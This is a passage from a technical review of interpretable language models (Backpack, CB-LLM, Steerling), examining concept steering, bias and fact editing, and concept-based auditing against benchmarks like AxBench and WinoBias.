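For the same degree of control, the Backpack's text is clearly better than PPLM's. When 35% of the texts are on topic, the Backpack's MAUVE score is 0.83, while PPLM's would be roughly 0.5. The Backpack also relies less on repeating the topic words. But even at its strongest setting, nearly two thirds of its texts miss the topic, and a text can count as on topic without being any good. One published sample for "fashion", at medium strength, mostly repeats the word "fashion". Hewitt and colleagues computed MAUVE across all the topics together, so the score could be high even if one topic failed this way.

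### Setting a concept variable by hand

The CB-LLM generators have one concept variable for each class of text. To steer them, Sun and colleagues set the target concept's variable to 100 and the others to 0, then generate 100 tokens without a prompt. The concept layer feeds directly into the output head, so the effect on each prediction is easy to calculate. If "sports" had a weight of 0.02 for the word "season", raising its variable from 0 to 100 would add 2 to that word's logit at every position.

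A separately trained classifier then checked whether the text belonged to the target class. The bottom row below shows the result expected if the setting had no effect, assuming each class is the target equally often.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| CB-LLM trained without the adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| No effect | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

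Sun and colleagues describe the models without the adversary as close to random. This is a fair description for SST2, but on AG News and DBpedia these models do two to three times better than chance, so the adversary greatly strengthens control that already exists.

Judging by the perplexity scores, the text was usually somewhat less fluent than that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. The published comparison marks the ordinary model "No" for steering, which understates what it can do. Every text in these datasets has a class label, so one could fine-tune an ordinary model with the label written at the start of each text and then steer it by typing the label. The success rates show that the variables work as controls, but without that baseline they don't show that a bottleneck is needed for such control.

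Sun and colleagues' chatbot identified harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy on its test set, and its responses followed the manual setting, benign or toxic, 91% of the time. Because the setting can also make responses toxic, it protects users only if they can't change it. The test set contained ordinary examples, so the detection accuracy is little evidence of how well the chatbot would identify requests disguised to avoid detection.

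### How Steerling adds a concept

In Steerling, the most direct way to steer would be to change a concept's activation in the concept module. The exact split of the logits would then predict the result for every token. Madsen and colleagues promote a concept differently. They scale its embedding $K_c$ to length one and add it to the hidden state in the transformer layers before the module:

$$e_c=\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert},\qquad h_t^{(l)}\leftarrow h_t^{(l)}+\gamma\,e_c\quad\text{for every layer } l\ge L_{\text{inj}}$$

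The program does this at every masked position $t$, with strength $\gamma$, in every layer from $L_{\text{inj}}$ onwards. The remaining layers then process the altered hidden state, and the concept module computes all its activations from the result. Adding "sports" might therefore also activate "television" or suppress something in the unknown concepts. Once the model has computed the new logits, the split still accounts for them exactly, but it can't be used to predict them beforehand.

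*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), Guide Labs' presentation of the method, says steering has "predictable effects" because every logit is a linear function of the concept activations. This holds for direct edits to those activations, but the effect of adding a vector several layers earlier is about as hard to predict in Steerling as in any other transformer.

Madsen and colleagues see a different advantage. For an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate a steering vector from examples, whereas $K_c$ is a parameter that Steerling already uses. But Steerling uses it only after the last transformer layer, and pretraining did not specifically encourage the earlier layers to associate the same vector with the same concept.

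The strength needs adjusting for each concept, because some embeddings line up with the output head much better than others. Madsen and colleagues choose a target $\tau$ and set

$$\gamma=\frac{\tau}{\max_y\,e_c\cdot W_y}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 6. A concept whose vector raises the logit of the token it promotes most by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 12, and one whose vector raises it by 2 gets a strength of 3. This equalises the direct effect of adding the vector once, but not how the layers in between transform repeated additions.

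Suppression has two parts. The program adds the vector with a negative $\gamma$, and it also lowers the logits of the words that the concept favours:

$$\ell_y\leftarrow\ell_y-s\cdot\max(0,\ e_c\cdot W_y)$$

The maximum is there because a concept vector lowers some tokens' logits, and plain subtraction would raise them. When Madsen and colleagues used plain subtraction on a concept for academic and commercial publishing, they promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". With the maximum, tokens whose logits the concept vector lowers keep their original logits.

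This second part is entirely predictable but quite crude. The penalty is the same at every position, whether or not the concept is active there, so it works like a list of discouraged words. Here the concept vector only supplies the list, and one could apply such a list to any language model. The model can still express the idea in other words.

### Teaching the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts, using a procedure based on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A language model judge gave each 128-token text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for fluency and coherence. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. In the prompted condition, they put the concept's name and description before the text. The two 10-billion-token rows come from short trial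 runs on a mixture with extra mathematics.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, no steering training, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, with steering training, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
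| After full mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before steering was part of training, steered text expressed more of the concept than prompted text did, but it was much worse written, so prompting had the higher combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active, but the added vector could still have affected the words by reaching the output head through the residual.

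Guide Labs therefore added two losses in mid-training. For these it used about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens instead of whole chunks. The program adds a concept's vector at the set of positions $I$ that carry its label, and the "respond" loss rewards the concept module for noticing:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{respond}}=-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\log k_{c,t}$$

An activation of 0.1 costs 2.30 and an activation of 0.9 costs only 0.11. A concept can be active and still promote filler words, so the "express" loss rewards the model for favouring the set $T_c$ of words that are unusually common in passages about the concept:

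$$\mathcal L_{\text{express}}=-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\log\sum_{y\in T_c}p_t(y)$$

where $p_t(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ at position $t$. If the set's total probability rises from 5% to 50%, this loss falls from 3.00 to 0.69. The usual language modelling loss stays on to keep the text coherent, while the losses that normally train the concept module are off. Four short phases near the start of mid-training, 90 steps each, were enough for both losses to level off.

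Mid-training raised the steering score from 1.020 to 1.148. The new losses probably account for only part of this gain, because in the trial runs ten billion tokens of ordinary training raised the score to 1.088. Adding the steering phases raised it to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text. The full run may have scored lower than this because its steering phases came at the beginning and some of their effect wore off over the rest of the 150 billion tokens, but the two runs also used different data.

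The final score nearly matches the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score was measured on the earlier model. Madsen and colleagues report no prompting score for the mid-trained model, which is better at most things and may well be better at following a prompt. The mid-trained model is also a base model, without the instruction tuning that makes prompts effective in a chatbot.

Taking the harmonic mean of two averages also overstates the performance of any method with uneven results. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores the reverse, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is useful. When the harmonic mean was computed for each text and then averaged, Steerling's score rose from 0.843 to 0.963, but there is no such figure for prompting.

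In an earlier test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, Nguyen reported a harmonic mean of 0.997, and the steered text kept 84% of the unsteered text's quality. That test didn't compare steering with prompting. Nguyen argues against prompting because hostile inputs can override a system prompt, examples take up space in the context, and a successful prompt doesn't show which internal mechanism produced the result.

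### Steering ordinary models on AxBench

AxBench is a much larger test of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. They used each method to work the concept into the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, they chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five.

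These are the results, averaged over the two layers in each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to hidden states) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector per concept) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average hidden states with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
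| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Using the larger model greatly improved prompting but not the trained vector. Strengthening any steering method made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Recovered features did very badly here, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to poor automatic labels. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples didn't help.

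The reason may be that detecting a concept is different from making the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature that responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a feature that makes words like "hair" more likely produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair. They measure a feature's ability to produce a concept by strengthening the feature once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and checking how much more likely the tokens it promotes most become.

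Keeping only features that did well on this check gave scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, about three times the AxBench figures. Much of that gain did not come from the filter, since Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also appears to drop the concepts whose features steer badly, while LoRA and the other methods were tested on all 500 concepts.

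In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball". The best-matched features steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as AxBench's LoRA. Here too, the test used only concepts that had a good feature, and LoRA had been scored on different concepts. Prompting also improved with simpler labels, so it stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, useful for checking what a feature does but less useful in a product.

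Fairness matters less to someone who just wants the text, and a later paper found almost the same result for prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for its own prompts on Gemma 2 9B, close to the original. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that prompting has an advantage partly because some concepts come with training instructions from mathematics datasets but are tested with general ones. This mismatch hurts methods that need training and doesn't affect prompts.

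Trained methods have also improved. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a small trained add-on called a shift adapter scored 0.867 on the AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, and LoRA scored 0.914. Both scores are higher than the original score for prompting, but they come from shorter answers to different instructions, so we can't tell from them whether either method is better than prompting.

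Steerling's score of 1.148 can't be compared directly with the other scores either, because its test didn't score instruction following, used a different judge and different concepts, and averaged the scores before taking the harmonic mean.

### What a handle adds to a prompt

Steerling's clearest advantage over a recovered feature is that each concept has a name and a vector from the start, so a user can turn it up without searching for the right feature or collecting examples. ReFT-r1 offers a similar convenience in an ordinary model. With 144 examples per concept, it trains a single vector to both detect and produce a named concept, much as the respond and express losses do in Steerling. Wu and colleagues released such vectors for 16,000 concepts. No published test compares them with built-in concepts on the same text and labels.

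Steering has not yet shown a clear advantage over prompting. On the available scores, steering Steerling puts more of the concept into the text than prompting does but produces worse writing, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Prompting improved so much between the two sizes of Gemma that it will probably be harder to beat in larger, instruction-tuned models. Steerling's instruction tuning left out the steering losses, and Madsen and colleagues give no steering scores for the resulting model.

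A built-in control would be most valuable where a prompt fails, for example when a user's message contradicts the operator's instructions. A suitable test would give the instruction-tuned Steerling requests that conflict with a chosen concept, then compare steering, a system prompt and both together, scoring each answer separately. Nguyen argues that hostile inputs can override prompts, which implies that steering should work better than a system prompt in this test. This is still untested, and a determined user might also be able to write a message that counteracts the added vector.

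## Can editing the parts remove bias or change what a model knows?

Steering pushes a model towards a topic while it writes, but correcting a bias or an outdated fact requires a lasting change that applies in every sentence and affects nothing else. A Backpack looks well suited to such changes because a word has the same sense vectors wherever it occurs.

### Finding and removing sense 10

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on sense 10 after finding by inspection that it carries the gender bias of many profession words. These are some of the tokens whose scores sense 10 changes most.

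| Sense 10 of "nurse" | Score | Sense 10 of "developer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional | +12.21 | She | −15.27 |
| She | +11.62 | herself | −15.14 |
| himself | −13.38 | her | −13.02 |
| His | −13.24 | corruption | −12.34 |

The sense encodes more than gender. Deleting it from "nurse" removes the boost for "She" but also a slightly larger boost for "professional".

To measure the bias, they took 40 professions from WinoBias, a dataset for testing gender bias, and put them into 13 prompts such as "My CEO said that". Each prompt contains one profession, gives no hint of the person's gender and ends where a pronoun could follow. The bias ratio is the average, over all prompts $x$, of how many times likelier the model makes the favoured pronoun:

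$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\text{he}\mid x)}{p(\text{she}\mid x)},\ \frac{p(\text{she}\mid x)}{p(\text{he}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A model that always gave "he" and "she" equal probability would score 1. Taking the larger fraction stops a bias towards "she" for nurses from cancelling a bias towards "he" for CEOs. But a few extreme cases can dominate the average. For instance, ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 10.5 average 4.3.

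Hewitt and colleagues edited the Backpack by either setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero or multiplying it by a number they fitted for each profession on five other prompts.

For comparison, they edited an ordinary transformer with a method based on earlier work on word vectors. They estimated a gender direction $g=W_{\text{he}}-W_{\text{she}}$ from the two pronouns' vectors and removed it from the profession's input vector:

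$$W_{\text{nurse}}\leftarrow W_{\text{nurse}}-\frac{W_{\text{nurse}}\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

They also tried removing only a fitted fraction of it.

| | Bias ratio | Fall in the ratio | Fall in the excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | – | – |
| Gender direction removed | 6.72 | 4% | 5% |
| Fitted fraction removed | 7.02 | 0% | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | – | – |
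| Sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 34% | 44% |
| Sense 10 scaled by a fitted number | 2.16 | 50% | 65% |

The last column shows the published reductions of 44% and 65%. For example, removing the sense gives (4.34 − 2.88) / (4.34 − 1) = 44%. This is a reasonable way to calculate the reduction, since the ratio can't fall below 1, but the ratio itself fell by half at best.

### The arithmetic of the edit

Suppose sense 10 of "CEO" scores "he" 2 logits above "she" and has a weight of 0.5 in one prompt. It then contributes 1 logit to the gap between the pronouns. Removing it multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, so odds of 3 to 1 become about 1.1 to 1. In a prompt where the sense has a weight of 0.1, the same edit reduces odds of 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

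Removing the whole sense can also overshoot. Suppose that everything else in a prompt about a nurse favours "he" by 1 logit, while sense 10 favours "she" by 1.5. The net difference of 0.5 logits makes "she" 1.6 times as likely as "he". Deleting the sense makes "he" 2.7 times as likely as "she", whereas keeping two thirds of it makes them equally likely. This may be why the fitted version did better than complete removal.

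These calculations are exact for a single prediction, because editing a sense vector leaves its weight unchanged.

The effect is harder to predict in generated text. The model will usually keep using whichever pronoun it writes first, so the edit mainly affects that first choice. Nobody could calculate from the sense vectors how the rest of a long story would change.

### What the gender test leaves out

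Hewitt and colleagues describe this as a limited setting. Each prompt contains one profession, and the score compares only two pronouns. (They also found that the edit slightly raised the probability of "they" relative to "he" and "she".) A model could pass this test and still describe male and female nurses, or rate their job applications, differently. The test also doesn't measure whether the edit makes the model worse at predicting other things about nurses.

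The transformer baseline is weak because it edits one input vector along one direction, estimated from one pair of words. The twelve layers that process the result could still derive the stereotype that nurses are female from the rest of the vector. The Backpack was also less biased before any edit, which Hewitt and colleagues can't explain, so the gap between 2.16 and 6.72 overstates the edit's effect.

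Senses other than sense 10 may also encode gender. *Unpacking Social Biases*, a Stanford student project by Garg, Sallade and Cantillon, compared the sense vectors of professions, genders and ethnic groups, and reported the strongest biases in senses 4, 12 and 14. Similarity between vectors is only indirect evidence of what a model will write.

### The same edit in Chinese

Sun and Hewitt repeated the experiment with their Chinese Backpack, in which the word for a profession usually has two characters. They edited one character of each word, such as 兵 ("arms") in 士兵 ("soldier"), and calculated the same bias ratio over five prompts.

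| | Transformer | Transformer, gender direction removed | Backpack | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 70.32 | 55.55 | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| Police | 20.93 | 20.47 | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor | 6.58 | 6.19 | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher | 2.45 | 2.40 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

The edit reduced the bias for every word, and by more than the baseline did. But the edited Backpack still gave one pronoun 21 times the probability of the other after "soldier", and it remained more biased than the unedited transformer for "teacher".

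Halving a sense should halve its effect on the logits, so the ratio should be the geometric mean of its values before and after complete removal. For "soldier" this predicts $\sqrt{58.13\times 21.34}=35.2$, close to the measured 34.95. The predictions for the other three words are within 0.1 of the measured values. The mechanism therefore works as described, even where most of the bias remains.

Finding the right sense was harder than in English. Comparing the sense vectors for "he" and "she" pointed to sense 3, but the published results are for sense 15. Reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but did not generalise to other words. Sun and Hewitt suspect that gender information is spread over several senses because the model is small and had limited training.

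Surprisingly, removing sense 15 from both characters worked less well than removing it from only one. Since the contributions add up, the other character's sense 15 must have made the less favoured pronoun more likely, unless removing both overcorrected. Someone therefore has to check each character's scores before removing a sense.

### Debiasing ordinary models

Later work on ordinary models provides much stronger baselines. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job applicants to interview. The prompts included instructions not to discriminate, which worked in simple tests. When the prompts also described a real company or limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical applicants differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over White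 applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. In every layer, they estimated a direction $u$ from the difference between the average hidden states for two groups, and moved each hidden state $h$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$$

If male applicants averaged 3 along this direction and female applicants −1, every hidden state's value along it would be set to the midpoint, 1. The researchers did this for both race and gender, at every position in the text. Removing the direction completely, by setting the value to 0, severely damaged the two Gemma 3 models.

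The edit kept all the measured gaps below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only hint of the applicant's race, although Karvonen and Marks had estimated the directions from synthetic texts that stated race or implied it with names. Scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

These results measure decisions instead of pronouns, so we can't compare them directly with the Backpack's. Karvonen and Marks also did not try to remove every association between, say, nurses and women. But their edit worked in models at least 70 times as large as the Backpack and in more realistic situations, so reducing bias doesn't require built-in parts.

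A Backpack lets someone calculate in advance how an edit will affect the next word, while an edit to an ordinary model's hidden states can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of models that recommend books and films, tested removing a gender direction from five layers of two Qwen models. It reports that the recommendations for otherwise identical male and female users became more different, possibly because the edit destabilised the models' output.

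A single measure of bias can also mislead. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared six debiasing methods on three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Before any debiasing, Qwen3-4B showed almost no overall gender bias when answering questions that the text left open (0.14, where 0 is ideal). But it gave the stereotypical sentence in a pair a higher probability 57.5% of the time on the CrowS-Pairs test and 67.5% of the time on StereoSet, a similar test. An unbiased model would score 50% on both.

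Their own method, Acmite, trains a small add-on so that inserting a stereotype into the prompt changes the model's predictions as little as possible. The add-on switches on only for inputs that resemble a known stereotype. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.4% to 59.4%, and the model's average score on three general tests fell by 1.3 points. BiasEdit, which changes selected weights, brought the small Phi-4 model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 61% to 38%. So removing stereotypes from ordinary models remains an unsolved problem, and the Backpack's sense edit has not yet been tested in this way.

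### Moving the MacBook from Apple to HP

Hewitt and colleagues used a similar edit to change a fact. They took every sense vector of "MacBook", removed the part that pointed towards "Apple", and added a matching amount of "HP". With $r$ for the word to remove and $a$ for the word to add, the new sense vector is

$$\tilde C(x)_s=C(x)_s+\frac{C(x)_s\cdot W_r}{\lVert W_r\rVert^2}\left(\frac{W_a}{\phi}-W_r\right),\qquad \phi=\frac{\lVert W_a\rVert^2}{\lVert W_r\rVert^2}$$

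(The paper prints the length of a sense vector in the first denominator, apparently by mistake, since this would not remove "Apple" exactly.)

Suppose the vectors for "Apple" and "HP" are at right angles, and one sense of "MacBook" gives "Apple" a score of 4 and "HP" a score of 0.5. After the edit, "Apple" gets 0 and "HP" gets 4.5. The edit doesn't change a sense that gave "Apple" a score of 0. In practice, the two companies' vectors probably point partly in the same direction, so the score would not transfer as exactly.

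The only evidence is a few samples of the edited model's text. One links the MacBook's arrival to "a 15-year flood of HP available laptops". In another, the footballer Tom Brady has moved from the Patriots to the Colts. Hewitt and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't measure how often the edit works or what else it changes.

The samples also show that the edit changes the model's associations more than its beliefs. It affects what the model predicts after "MacBook", but not after "HP" or "Apple", whose sense vectors stay the same. The edit would therefore not make the model more likely to mention the MacBook when asked to list HP's products. Moving the fact properly would require finding and editing every word connected with it.

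### Choosing the senses automatically

Finding sense 10 took human inspection, but Hewitt and colleagues automated the search in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. They specify each behaviour with one simple example, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", and test whether the model also gets it right in longer, more natural text.

The program picks a few sense vectors per example by their contextualization weights. If $\alpha_{tc}$ is the weight of sense vector $c$ when the model predicts token $t$, its importance is

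$$\sum_t \alpha_{tc}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_t\alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first sum covers the tokens of the example's continuation, here "Yaren", and the second term is the average total weight in ordinary text. The constant $\lambda$ is usually 1,000, which heavily penalises senses that the model uses often. If a sense of "the" has a weight of 0.6 in the example and an average of 0.5 in ordinary text, its importance is about −499. If a sense of "aur", a word piece in "Nauru", has weights of 0.4 and 0.00001, its importance is 0.39, so it ranks higher.

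Training then changes only the chosen vectors, moving them towards the output-head rows of the correct tokens. Whenever the model later gives weight to those senses of "aur", the tokens that make up "Yaren" score higher than before.

This method selects senses by how much the model uses them, regardless of what they encode. For "The sheriff said", training makes some senses of "sheriff" favour words like "her". The method may therefore only offset the stereotype, whereas removing sense 10 deleted it.

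Hewitt and colleagues limited how much the edits could raise the model's loss on general text. The table gives the results for the 170-million-parameter Backpack under the strictest limit, an increase of 0.001%. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and LoRA trains small additions to the weights.

| | Tests passed before | Sense vectors | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" within a factor of 1.5 | 9.2% | +12.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
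| Agreement of rare verbs | 56.4% | +10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Capitals | 9.9% | +2.6 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 76.3% | +1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chief executives | 3.1% | +1.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Recent people and events | 23.0% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | 29.6% | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Editing sense vectors clearly works best here, but the results are modest. When the loss was allowed to rise by up to 0.1%, the average gain was 8.6 points for sense vectors, 5.7 for full fine-tuning and 3.4 for LoRA. After its sense vectors are edited, the model still fails nearly four fifths of the pronoun tests and seven eighths of the tests on capitals.

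### Side effects

An edit can stay within the limit on general text and still worsen predictions on text related to its target, so Hewitt and colleagues tested texts where the edit might generalize too far. After training the model not to predict a stereotype about a group, they measured its loss on a dictionary definition of that group. Under the 0.1% limit, sense editing raised this loss from 51.9 to 59.1, while LoRA raised it by 2.1 and full fine-tuning by 0.1. Sense editing also raised the loss by 5.4 on ordinary sentences with the subjects and verbs from the grammar examples.

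The strictest limit reduced both increases to 0.1 or less, but it also made the gains smaller. The pronoun edits caused no measurable harm under any limit. If a passage had already called a nurse "her", the model was as good as before at continuing with "she".

Training a sense of "researchers" to avoid "coldhearted" also changes the scores of other words, including ones that a definition needs.

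### Competition from an ordinary transformer

MEMIT is an editing tool for ordinary models. It calculates what hidden state at the end of a sentence's subject would produce the desired answer, then changes the weights of several feed-forward networks to produce that state. Hewitt and colleagues tested it on Pythia 6.9B, an open transformer, allowing the loss to rise by 0.01%. Given only the example sentence, as in the other tests, MEMIT gained 7.3 points on pronouns and 2.7 on capitals. When they also marked the subject, such as "nurse" or "Romania", the gains rose to 32.2 and 21.0.

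Under the same limit, sense editing gained 11.7 and 4.3 points on these two tasks in the Backpack. The comparison is loose because Pythia has about 40 times as many parameters and MEMIT got the extra hint. But someone who already knows which fact to correct can easily mark its subject, so needing the hint hardly rules out MEMIT in practice. On verb agreement, sense editing gained 15.1 points, while MEMIT with the hint lost 0.2.

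### Passing the edit to a larger model

A developer who won't replace a large transformer with a Backpack could still borrow the Backpack's edits. Hewitt and colleagues ran a small Backpack before and after editing, took the difference between its log-probabilities, and added it to those of GPT-J, which is 35 times as large:

$$\log p_{\text{GPT-J}}^{\text{new}}(y)=\log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(y)+\beta\big(\log p_{\text{edited}}(y)-\log p_{\text{original}}(y)\big)+\text{constant}$$

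The constant makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ is as close to 1 as the limit on the loss allows. Suppose the edit raises the log-probability of a capital by 2 in the Backpack and barely changes those of other words. If $\beta$ is 1 and GPT-J gives the capital a probability of 5%, the edit raises it to about 28%, above the 20% needed to pass the test.

The two models must use the same tokens. Running the Backpack twice takes little more computation than running it once, because both versions have the same weights on their senses and the program only has to recompute the final sum.

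| Allowed rise in loss | Borrowed Backpack edits | Full fine-tuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +8.3 | +11.5 | +10.8 |
| 0.01% | +5.6 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| 0.001% | +4.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

The figures are gains in percentage points, averaged across the six tasks. Borrowing the edits works best under the strictest limit, but training GPT-J itself works better under looser ones.

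Bias edits transfer less well than the edits do on average. Under the strictest limit, the pronoun edits gained 12.0 points in the Backpack but only 4.7 in GPT-J. The borrowed difference corrects the Backpack's pronoun preference for each profession, and GPT-J's preference may be stronger, weaker or in the opposite direction. Factual edits don't have this problem because the correct capital is the same for both models. The capital edits gained 4.2 points in GPT-J and 2.6 in the Backpack.

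## Do the parts help people audit a model?

An explanation can be easy to read without helping anyone catch a model's mistakes, and very few studies have tested whether it does help. An auditor wants to know why an output occurred, whether the fault behind it affects other outputs, and whether a fix worked. Concept variables seem well suited to this because each has a name and a contribution that one can calculate.

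### What people thought of classifier explanations

A CB-LLM classifier explains a decision by listing the five concepts that contributed most to it. Sun and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the concepts and the explanations. In one task, the workers saw a concept's name and the five texts that most activated the concept, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the name.

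| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Comparison | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

In the other task, the workers compared two explanations of the same prediction. They preferred the CB-LLM's explanation 50% of the time and the alternative 29% of the time, and called them equally good 14% of the time. (The published shares add up to only 92%.)

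The study was small, with each single-dataset score in the table averaging 15 ratings and covering only the five concepts with the strongest activations. The comparison is also unclear, because the main text describes a bottleneck classifier trained on concept labels from Llama 3, while the appendix describes randomly chosen texts and concepts. The appendix's sample question supports the second description, since the rival explanation for a negative review includes "Excellent odor removal" and "Competitive interest rates". If the comparison was random, people preferred a random explanation more than a quarter of the time, and on film reviews they rated random texts as highly as the real ones.

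Sun and colleagues describe these as tests of faithfulness, but the workers could only judge whether an explanation sounded reasonable. If the model's reasons are bad, a faithful explanation should sound unreasonable. For example, the model's explanation of a haircut review, "No valet service", would score badly here, but an auditor could use it to see that something is wrong with the classifier.

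### Deleting a concept and inspecting the changes

Concept unlearning goes further by testing the effects of an edit. Sun and colleagues delete a concept by switching off its variable or setting its weights to zero, then check which predictions change.

One example is a review of a taco shop. The customer liked the clean, cool room but found the food bland and probably won't return. The classifier labeled the review negative, and its most active concepts were "Unappetizing food", "Clean and inviting ambiance" and "Quiet and relaxing atmosphere". This suggests that the food concept caused the negative prediction, and deleting "Unappetizing food" confirms it by changing the prediction to positive.

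To test how general the effect was, Sun and colleagues deleted the concept across the whole test set. This changed 370 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model, trained to detect whether one statement follows from another, classified 313 of those reviews (85%) as strongly implying unappetizing food. Deleting "Overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions, and the model classified 2,162 of those reviews (79%) as strongly implying that something was overpriced.

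These figures are useful but lack a baseline. The 79% is much less impressive if half of all negative reviews complain about prices than if a tenth do. In the other 564 reviews, the "Overpriced" variable could have been detecting general negativity, which its training targets encouraged.

Whether the fix worked depends on what it was for. Sun and colleagues suggest that a classifier might judge quality better without this concept, because people in different places disagree about what is overpriced, but they can't test this without labels for quality alone. Measured against the customers' ratings, the edit made the classifier less accurate. The classifier originally got about 740 of Yelp's 38,000 test reviews wrong, so nearly 2,000 of the 2,726 changed predictions must have been right before. The new prediction for the taco review also seems wrong, since a customer who won't return has not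 written a positive review.

Deleting one concept may also leave another that covers the same complaint. The top concepts for the haircut review included "Excessive fees" but not "Overpriced", so the price could still count against the business after the edit. A stricter test would be to add or remove a price complaint in otherwise identical reviews and check whether the edited classifier's prediction still changes.

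### Which words in the prompt mattered

Generated text is harder to audit than a classification because it consists of many predictions and has no class label to check. For any chunk of Steerling's output, Madsen and colleagues provide the prompt words that influenced it, the concepts that contributed to it and similar passages from the training data.

They score the prompt's words with integrated gradients, an older method that follows a logit as a word gradually appears. The word's vector starts as the vector of the mask token, $T_{\text{mask}}$, and moves in $S$ equal steps to its real value, $T_i$. At each step $s$, the program computes the gradient of the output token's logit, which measures how the logit responds to a tiny change in the vector. The word's score is

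$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(T_i-T_{\text{mask}})\cdot\nabla_{T^{(s)}}\,\ell_y$$

where $T^{(s)}$ is the vector at step $s$. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and masking "France" would lower the logit of "Paris" from 9 to 3. With four steps, the terms in the sum might be 2, 6, 12 and 4. Their average is 6, the true effect of the word. The last term alone, which uses only the gradient at the real word, would give 4.

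The mask vector is a suitable starting point because masks appear throughout Steerling's training. Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, though Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path that way. In training, each position holds either a word or a mask, never a blend of the two.

The scores equal the effect of masking a word only if the program moves one word at a time and takes enough steps. If all the words move together, the program needs fewer runs, but a word's score can differ from the effect of masking it. An auditor can check a doubtful score by masking the word and running the model again. None of the four interpretability metrics in the Steerling paper includes this check.

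### Which concepts contributed

The concept report adds up each concept's contribution to the logits of the tokens the model wrote:

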